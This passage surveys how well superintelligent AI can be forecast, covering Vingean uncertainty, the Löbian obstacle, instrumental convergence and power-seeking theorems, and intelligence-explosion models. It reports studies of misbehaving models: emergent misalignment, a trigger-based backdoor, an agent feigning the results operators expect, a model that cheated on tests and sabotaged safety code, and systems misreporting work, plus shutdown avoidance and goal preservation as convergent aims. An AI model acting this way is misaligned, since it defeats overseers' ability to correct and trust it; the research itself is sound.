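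Predicting a result from an agent's goals also requires that the agent can overcome whatever opposes it. Kasparov and Deep Blue both wanted to win their 1997 match, and either would have beaten nearly any other player, but a spectator who knew this still had little idea which of them would win. Similarly, if several superintelligences have incompatible goals, we may know all of those goals and still have little idea which will be achieved.

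### When the goal is unknown

Uncertainty about the goal weakens these predictions the most. Suppose a chess master gets the result she wants 99 times in 100, ignoring draws. If you think there is a probability q that she wants to win, and that otherwise she wants to lose, your estimate of her chance of winning is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). This is 99 per cent if you are certain that she wants to win, about 89 per cent if q is 90 per cent, and 50 per cent if q is 50 per cent.

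Making the player stronger hardly helps you predict the result. If she always got the result she wanted, her chance of winning would be q, the probability that she wants to win. Your confidence about the result can't rise much above your confidence about her goal. If she could have any of a hundred goals, each leading to a different result, and you have no reason to favour any of them, each result has a probability of 1 per cent.

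An agent's greater ability can even make results harder to predict. An incompetent driver who secretly wants to take you to another city will probably get lost a few streets from your home, while a competent one will get you there. People who don't know what an agent wants can at least expect a weak one to leave most things roughly as they were, but this expectation becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more powerful.

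Deep Blue is an unusually favourable example because its programmers gave it its aim themselves, and the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win. Knowing a system's goal can also leave us unable to predict much. If we knew only that a superintelligence wanted to make the world better, we would need to know what it counted as better before we could say much about the world it would make.

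We might try to infer an agent's goal from the results of its past actions. If a short description fits all of those results, it may be the goal, and we can expect more results of the same kind. Most of us learn what our friends want this way. But more than one goal can fit the same record. A driver who has taken you to the airport ten times may want to help you, or may work there and like having company. You would find out which if you asked to go to the railway station instead.

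The record is even weaker evidence if the agent knows that people are studying it. *Advanced agent properties* points out that an agent with a good understanding of human psychology could guess which results its operators expect and make sure they see them. Because this takes ability, past behaviour may become a less reliable guide to agents' goals as they become more capable, which is when we most want to know those goals. Some writers therefore prefer to use instrumental convergence to forecast an agent's means instead of its ends.

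### Approving a successor

A machine in an intelligence explosion would face a version of the same problem. To build a more intelligent successor, it would have to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* discusses how to reason about minds, including one's own future mind, under this limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the requirement as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to our goals, without being able to predict precisely what it will do.

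Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it is designing a smarter machine that follows the same rule. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it can't check them one by one, but it can try to prove that any action the successor takes will be safe. The successor acts only on what it has proved, so the first machine needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes this from trusting one particular judgement, since the first machine has to affirm every judgement the second might make.

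If both machines use the same system of proof, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem limits how far the first can trust its successor. A consistent system that can reason about its own proofs in the ordinary way can prove "if this is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the first machine can trust the successor's proofs only of statements that it can already prove itself, and not on the harder questions the successor is meant to settle. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

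Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed infinite chains of agents, each able to justify activating the next, in which the power of the proofs never fell below a set level. *Embedded Agency* cautions that the results apply only to limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as ruling out full certification of a successor, though it says probabilistic methods can partly get around it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. No automatic check that always finishes can approve all real improvements to a program and nothing else, unless it uses a bounded test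 of what counts as better.

These results concern proof, and a forecaster needs much less. A machine that was 99 per cent sure that its successor would keep its goal might reasonably build that successor. But small doubts add up over many generations. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goal, independently of the others, the original goal has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving fifty successions and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. Even a forecaster who knew the first machine's goal perfectly would then have to conclude that the hundredth successor was probably pursuing something else.

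## Predicting from values, competition and physical law

Bostrom thought a forecaster could say a good deal about a superintelligence without following its thoughts. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, he assumed Verticality and Superintelligence for the sake of argument and forecast what the world would then be like.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space as a growing sphere, with its edge moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the edge would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in under nine years and could cross the galaxy in about 200,000. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, and if another civilisation in it had built a superintelligence even a million years ago, the edge would have passed us by now. We see no sign of this. Bostrom rejected Vinge's explanation, that advanced civilisations become too weird for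 anyone to interact with, so he needs another. Either no other civilisation in the galaxy has built a superintelligence, or some superintelligences don't spread into space.

Bostrom also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, if two of them needed energy and one could produce it more cheaply, an economist would expect them to trade, without knowing what either wanted the energy for. The economist would be wrong if one could seize the other's power stations, and Bostrom suspected there might be no competitors at all.

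In his boldest forecast, Bostrom argued that people will create the first superintelligence or become it, so they should be able to influence its values, and that its technology would let it make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when it arrives. Each value corresponds to an end state, the world that contains as much as possible of whatever is valued. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once events start along a track, they continue to its end.

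If the only likely values were pleasure, knowledge and the survival of people as they are now, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the forecast would be a list of three worlds with those probabilities. This applies Vingean uncertainty to the whole of history, and doubts about the goal weaken the forecast just as much. The list would also be wrong if superintelligences with different values shared power and agreed on a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone.

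Bostrom also objected that if nobody could foresee anything past the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. This doesn't show that the future is predictable, though it is a good reason to hope so.

### What physics and mathematics rule out

In the same discussion, Nielsen looked for things that even a superintelligence could not do. Some people say there is no point in thinking further, because anything the laws of physics allow will become possible after the singularity. Nielsen replied that even if they are right, we still know rather little about what those laws allow.

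We can learn more about what physical law forbids without knowing anything about superhuman minds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and one of its less obvious consequences is that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists therefore think that such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982 two groups noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that had been available since the 1920s.

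Physical law can rule out some outcomes very precisely. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2030, it can't affect a star 100 light years away before 2130, and we can be about as sure of this as of anything in physics. But the speed-of-light limit rules out almost nothing about what will happen on Earth in 2031, because light crosses the planet in a fraction of a second.

Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous circuit from a compressed description of it. The time an ordinary computer needs grows exponentially with the length of the description, so a superintelligence running on ordinary computers could not solve large cases. Nielsen wrote that quantum computers face the same limit, which is probably true but has not been proved.

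That slip shows that any exclusion is only as reliable as the theory behind it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects arguments on both sides. We know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But people in the tenth century could not have set correct limits on what people in the twentieth would do, and our own understanding of the laws of the universe may also be wrong. This objection is weaker for chemistry than for most subjects, because chemists have tested its rules so often. It is a serious problem for predictions about human psychology, since people keep discovering surprising new ways to manipulate one another.

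Nielsen admitted that his exclusions were "arguably not so interesting". He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how political or economic institutions would change, since forecasters predict such changes badly even in our own society. He also doubted that superintelligent machines would want to run human affairs. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and a machine might want something that people don't compete for.

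### Means that most goals share

Instrumental convergence is the usual reply to Nielsen's doubt. A machine that doesn't aim to rule anyone might still need electricity, computers and the freedom to keep working, and people might be in its way. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. Bostrom (2012) combined the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He developed both ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

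If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to forecast some of what it will do. Bostrom used the term "convergent instrumental values" for things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Survival is the simplest example, because a machine that has been switched off can't fetch coffee or cure diseases. Other examples are resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping the same goal. A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, since the change would probably mean fewer paperclips.

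People already reason like this when they don't know what something is for. In an example Yampolskiy takes from Arbital, explorers find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy accepts Vinge's principle but still expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the same instrumental goals.

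However, "a wide range of goals" could mean most of the goals we can think of, most that are logically possible, or most that engineers might produce.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made the idea precise for one kind of agent. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the greatest total reward after discounting.

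In a simple example, a machine can either let itself be switched off for good or walk into a hall and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. Its four possible final states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and it cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so the machine does best to avoid being switched off in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, it would be 99 cases out of 100.

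The theorems generalise this kind of counting. You can rearrange any set of rewards among the states. If one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of what another action leads to, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second, provided that the agent can't reach either set in some other way. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), saying that optimal policies "tend to" take an action means that the action is optimal for most reward functions.

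Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power should concern only the future. E averages over the reward functions the observer thinks possible. The first factor keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the hall with three rooms has a power of 3/4 and being switched off has a power of 1/2. States with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions.

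None of this shows that machines will take resources from people. Turner and colleagues offer that only as a conjecture, for agents that care almost as much about later rewards as about earlier ones. Their proofs also assume an agent that acts optimally and can see everything relevant about its surroundings.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They considered a range of decision procedures, including random choice and choices learned from experience, and found that many are retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing a procedure's settings can redirect it towards many different results. They proved that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies. Turner has since called the earlier focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

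### Are most goals the right ones to count?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that counting reward functions tells us little about any particular agent. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If you swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways of rearranging his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

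In the same way, most arrangements of a machine's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown, but its training may have made those arrangements very unlikely. The theorems don't account for training. They describe what to expect from an agent if we know nothing about where its goals came from, but we usually know something about that.

Thorstad also shows that the counting can give a comforting answer. Suppose engineers replace the machine's off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers have an easy way to make machines safe, or a sensible machine would value the states in Dreamland similarly because they are much alike. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but accepting it means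 no longer treating every arrangement of rewards as equally relevant.

Thorstad's other main objection is to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To forecast a catastrophe, we would have to show that machines will want power enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

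Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal. This matters when the goal is easy to achieve. If a machine wants one cup of coffee and is almost certain to get it, a billion dollars would hardly raise its chances, so it's unclear whether the money promotes its goal in any sense that would lead it to act.

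Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepts the idea of randomly chosen goals in *Instrumental Convergence?* but draws weaker conclusions from it than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are picked at random. He finds that she is slightly biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires, and towards choices that leave her more options later. But he argues that we should not give better than even odds that she will promote her own survival or acquire resources.

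Suppose Sia can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value she places on each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, so it is rarely very good or very bad. It is her best option about 29 per cent of the time, while A and B are each best about 35 per cent of the time. This is a bias against leaving things to chance, but a forecaster who bet on it would be wrong nearly as often as one who guessed.

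Gallow's biases can also conflict. An action that keeps more choices open usually makes the future less certain, so one bias favours it and another counts against it. When a reader asked which bias would be stronger in a particular case, he replied that he had no idea.

One reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his models included anything like acquiring resources, so they couldn't show that Sia wouldn't acquire them. Another pointed out that Gallow lets Sia value each possible world independently of the others, whereas real agents value similar worlds similarly. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips probably also likes one with a million and one. Gallow replied that anyone who objects to his way of choosing desires at random should propose an alternative. This is fair, but it also suggests that his argument depends on a choice nobody knows how to make.

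### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what he thinks is right in the idea that such agents will seek power. He assumes only that an agent maximises its expected utility, and that we know nothing about its goals except that it has some. He compares positions by the set of lotteries each offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose it than the other. If the first position's set extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of something bad to get there.

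This gives some support to Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't remove options either, because the agent can ignore it.

However, real choices rarely give an agent everything it had before and more, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other two prefers the first position, where it can avoid the bad outcome, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2. We can't say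 which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would make nearly every goal easier to achieve, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they were already doing very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The theory might predict rather little in a crowded world where even the strongest agents can't get close to such power and trying is dangerous.

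An agent that seeks power in his sense need not take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so a forecaster still has to know something about their goals.

### When the makers make a mistake

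The track hypothesis is meant to supply those goals, but it assumes that nothing goes badly wrong. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence could get values its makers did not intend only if they made a serious mistake. Otherwise, he wrote, it would have its makers' values and would not change the most basic of them.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes a common reason for expecting an agent's values to stay the same. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue something it wants. This makes it harder to claim that changing one's goals is irrational in itself. But a machine that foresees a change can try to prevent it while it still has the old goal, so Bostrom's forecast can still hold for agents that plan ahead.

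Two of the positions described in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, also differ on whether the makers will stay in control. Both expect rapid progress towards superintelligence. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think whoever builds it first will control it and could dominate the world, while supporters of the extinction doctrine think nobody will be able to control it. If the dominance doctrine is right, a forecaster should study the governments and companies in the lead, but if the extinction doctrine is right, the leaders' values may be little help in predicting the outcome.

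Researchers already had many small examples of training that went wrong. Thorstad mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys, which collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks we can learn little about advanced systems from such cases, because the agents were so simple. Language models have learned from an enormous range of human writing and understand morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

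An experiment on GPT-4o itself makes this less reassuring. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained the model further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. None of the examples mentioned politics, ethics or AI. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

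Their comparisons showed that the flawed code alone was not responsible. When they changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the same code produced no broad misalignment. They also trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. It was then misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have missed it.

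Experts surveyed before the paper came out considered the result highly unexpected, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in very small models. By then researchers could roughly predict what such training would do, but they had learned this by seeing it happen.

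Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the affected models that resembled a "toxic persona". A few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage, so developers can correct this mistake if they notice it. Anthropic's researchers reported a more worrying case in November 2025. They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of the company's real training tasks, and it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to, such as trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself.

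These models are far from superintelligent, and the researchers set out to teach them bad habits, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often developers will fail by accident. The more important finding is that experts in 2025 misjudged the effect of 6,000 short examples on a well-known model, because Bostrom's forecast requires people to know which values their training will produce. The forecast also requires a machine that pursues one set of values consistently, and a model that gives an alarming answer to one question in five and ordinary answers to the rest hardly does that.

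### Known values and an unknown world

Bostrom pointed out that we might know little about the future even if the makers succeed and everyone knows exactly what the superintelligence values. It may be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most of what it values. For example, he asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible. Nobody can answer this without knowing which physical processes produce pleasure and how small or fast they could be.

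Even an apparently simple value can lead to a strange world. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. It would make each bench as small as its definition of a bench allowed, because that would yield far more of them, and it would have no reason to keep the parks. To predict what this world would look like, we would need to know the definition in detail, including how it applied to cases its makers had never considered.

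We might also predict an outcome correctly without being able to imagine it. A forecaster could correctly conclude that the universe will be full of extremely happy minds without knowing what their happiness feels like. Bostrom granted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but he still thought that people could usefully predict much of how posthumans would think and behave.

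## The view that there will be no sharp horizon

Hanson expected many of the same strange developments as Vinge. In his 1998 comment he accepted that the next century would probably bring a wider variety of minds, including people who had copied themselves into computers, sped themselves up and begun to modify themselves. He thought this might make the future harder to foresee, but he saw no sharp limit to our vision, which he wrote "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

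Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it does in weather forecasting. A forecaster is usually right about tomorrow, often right about the day after, and hardly better than the seasonal average two weeks ahead, but forecasting does not stop working on any particular day.

Forecasters may not see as far ahead, however, if change speeds up. Suppose a forecaster can see five years ahead at today's rate of change. If everything changed ten times as fast, five years' worth of change would happen in six months, and she could see only that far. At a thousand times today's rate she could see less than two days ahead, which for most purposes would be a sharp horizon. Hanson's comparison to fog therefore depends on another of his arguments, that progress will not speed up nearly so much.

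### A horizon for each observer

Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's idea in the same discussion, thought we might already have passed the horizon. He wrote that every prediction has an observer who estimates chosen quantities for some time ahead. Forecasts of population or oil prices may be fairly accurate, but he thought they no longer captured the progress of civilisation, which depends on how ideas and technical systems interact, and nobody can model that. Most people have never tried to understand it, so for them, in his view, the singularity has already arrived, and the future will look about as confusing as the present. Chislenko preferred the term "concept horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving.

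He also distrusted the curves that people extend to predict the date of the singularity. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. He thought we pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, so all of history looks like a preparation for it. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A boy who is a metre tall at four would reach that height before he turned sixteen.

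If most people are already past their horizon, though, being past it can't be as bad as Vinge feared, since they still make useful forecasts, like the passengers on a 747. Chislenko's point also allows for a sudden change. People might reach their horizons decades apart if progress is steady, but within a few months of each other if it is fast enough.

### Whether the easy improvements run out

In the usual story of an intelligence explosion, an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to make the next improvement sooner. Hanson pointed out that this assumes the task stays equally hard. An engineer who starts with the easiest improvements will find the later ones harder. Similarly, schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so more schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but steadily. For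 decades computers made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design work was getting harder too.

Hanson also thought people confused a one-time jump in wealth with faster growth. If calculation becomes cheaper, the world gets richer, but its economy need not grow any faster afterwards.

Thorstad developed this into a detailed critique in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, starting with how much growth the hypothesis needs. Advocates usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the increase would take twenty years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one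 of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Growth like this would also have to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population that year was a little over eight billion. The curve had described past growth well, but growth later slowed.

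Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of machine intelligence. He thinks such an unusual claim should start with a low probability and need strong evidence to raise it. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, just as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

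Bottlenecks are another reason for this view. If a machine can speed up only the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, however good the machine is. There are also physical limits, since the smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein modelling.

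Chess ratings are a poor example, because the scale is already logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The research organisation METR has since offered a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has grown exponentially for years, though it is debatable whether it measures intelligence.

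The bottleneck argument is sound, but it allows a lot of acceleration. Even a tenfold speed-up, which is far from infinite, would cut the forecaster's five years to six months.

Thorstad's objections to particular arguments for an explosion are stronger. Chalmers defended the claim that a more intelligent designer always produces proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also doubts that the difference was small. Bostrom suggested that machines could improve quickly by absorbing whole libraries or running on better hardware. Thorstad agrees, but says this gives no reason to think the improvements would continue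 for long.

He thinks diminishing returns come from the problem itself, so it makes no difference whether people or machines do the research. This is true of the difficulty of each discovery, but the speed of progress also depends on the number of researchers. Drug companies couldn't turn their discoveries into more chemists, but an AI company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers.

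### The evidence for an explosion

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked whether this growth in researchers could outpace the growing difficulty. The paper's more than twenty authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. They focus on software because new chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

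Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models for those ratings, and code is only one part of research. Chan and colleagues also note that the systems sometimes cheat and misreport their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that no system can yet develop its own successor unaided, and that this outcome isn't inevitable.

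To estimate what full automation would do, Chan and colleagues use a simple model. Let A be the quality of AI software, and let the number of AI researchers grow in proportion to A. Then

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, β measures how much harder progress gets as A rises, and c is a constant. The equation has the same form as the growth economics equation that Sandberg discussed. Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

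Averaging earlier estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result is very sensitive to r. The central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values at which progress would slow down. For example, if λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have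 come from better hardware, in which case the estimates of r are too high. On the other hand, they mostly leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

A shortage of computing power could stop an explosion even if r is above 1, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest training runs do. If they do, the little evidence available suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that automation has not yet produced the gains an explosion requires, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

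### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop that Good described becomes strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase must make research about 2.7 times as productive in turn, which takes a gain of about 15 per cent per point. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. At that rate, 6.5 points make research only about 1.8 times as productive, and the acceleration dies out.

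The estimate of 9 per cent is rough, and they think the gain has been rising. The calculation also assumes that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, a return of 1. With a return of 1.4, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would be about 11 per cent, much nearer to the estimated 9. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

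An acceleration could also be temporary. For example, if training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds ways to improve only one of them, training will still need at least half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also consider an acceleration confined to work like optimising code, where it is easy to check whether a change helped, while other abilities improve at the old pace.

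In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new model needs a three-month training run, there are only four rounds a year, so ability is finite on every date, however large the gains. Ord adds that growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so forecasters might have nearly as much trouble keeping up even without a mathematical singularity.

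Some people who expect AI to take over much of the research still doubt that this will make progress accelerate. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that the more agents and computing power a company puts into a problem, the more of the work will be wasted or repeated. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though he also expects socially destabilising changes within a few years.

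### From the laboratory to everyone else

Even a real acceleration inside a few companies might take years to reach the rest of the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still tools. They mean the comparison as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

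Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on separating the invention of a method from its use. In his slides, Narayanan goes from language models, a method, to a product such as an AI code editor, then to individuals using it to make simple programs, and finally to people changing how they do things because they can have software made to order. Each step takes time, and testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. In a newsletter post of May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden impacts. On this view, the effects arrive gradually over decades, and a forecaster can watch each stage for signs of the next.

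The figures on businesses fit this view so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Electricity was also slow to raise productivity.

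The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at the start don't guarantee gradual effects later. It disputes the inference that AI is like earlier technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. AI that can do research might also shorten the delays that slowed earlier technologies, by designing products and helping firms adapt to them.

Some effects of AI also don't depend on customers adopting a product. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Slow adoption would delay only the vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing for products that someone has to buy and learn to use.

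### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasts of when superhuman machines will arrive have a poor record or none. Good expected one in the twentieth century and was wrong. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has done better, since no such machine arrived before 2005, but it can't be judged until 2030 is over, and 25 years is a wide range. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within forty years, so that forecast can't be judged for decades.

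Claims about the present also differ widely. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI executives say the singularity has arrived, in the sense that machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution. The title of a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Much of the disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues is about definitions. Engineers who work faster with AI are enough to meet the executives' definition, but not enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, let alone for Vinge's minds that surpass ours.

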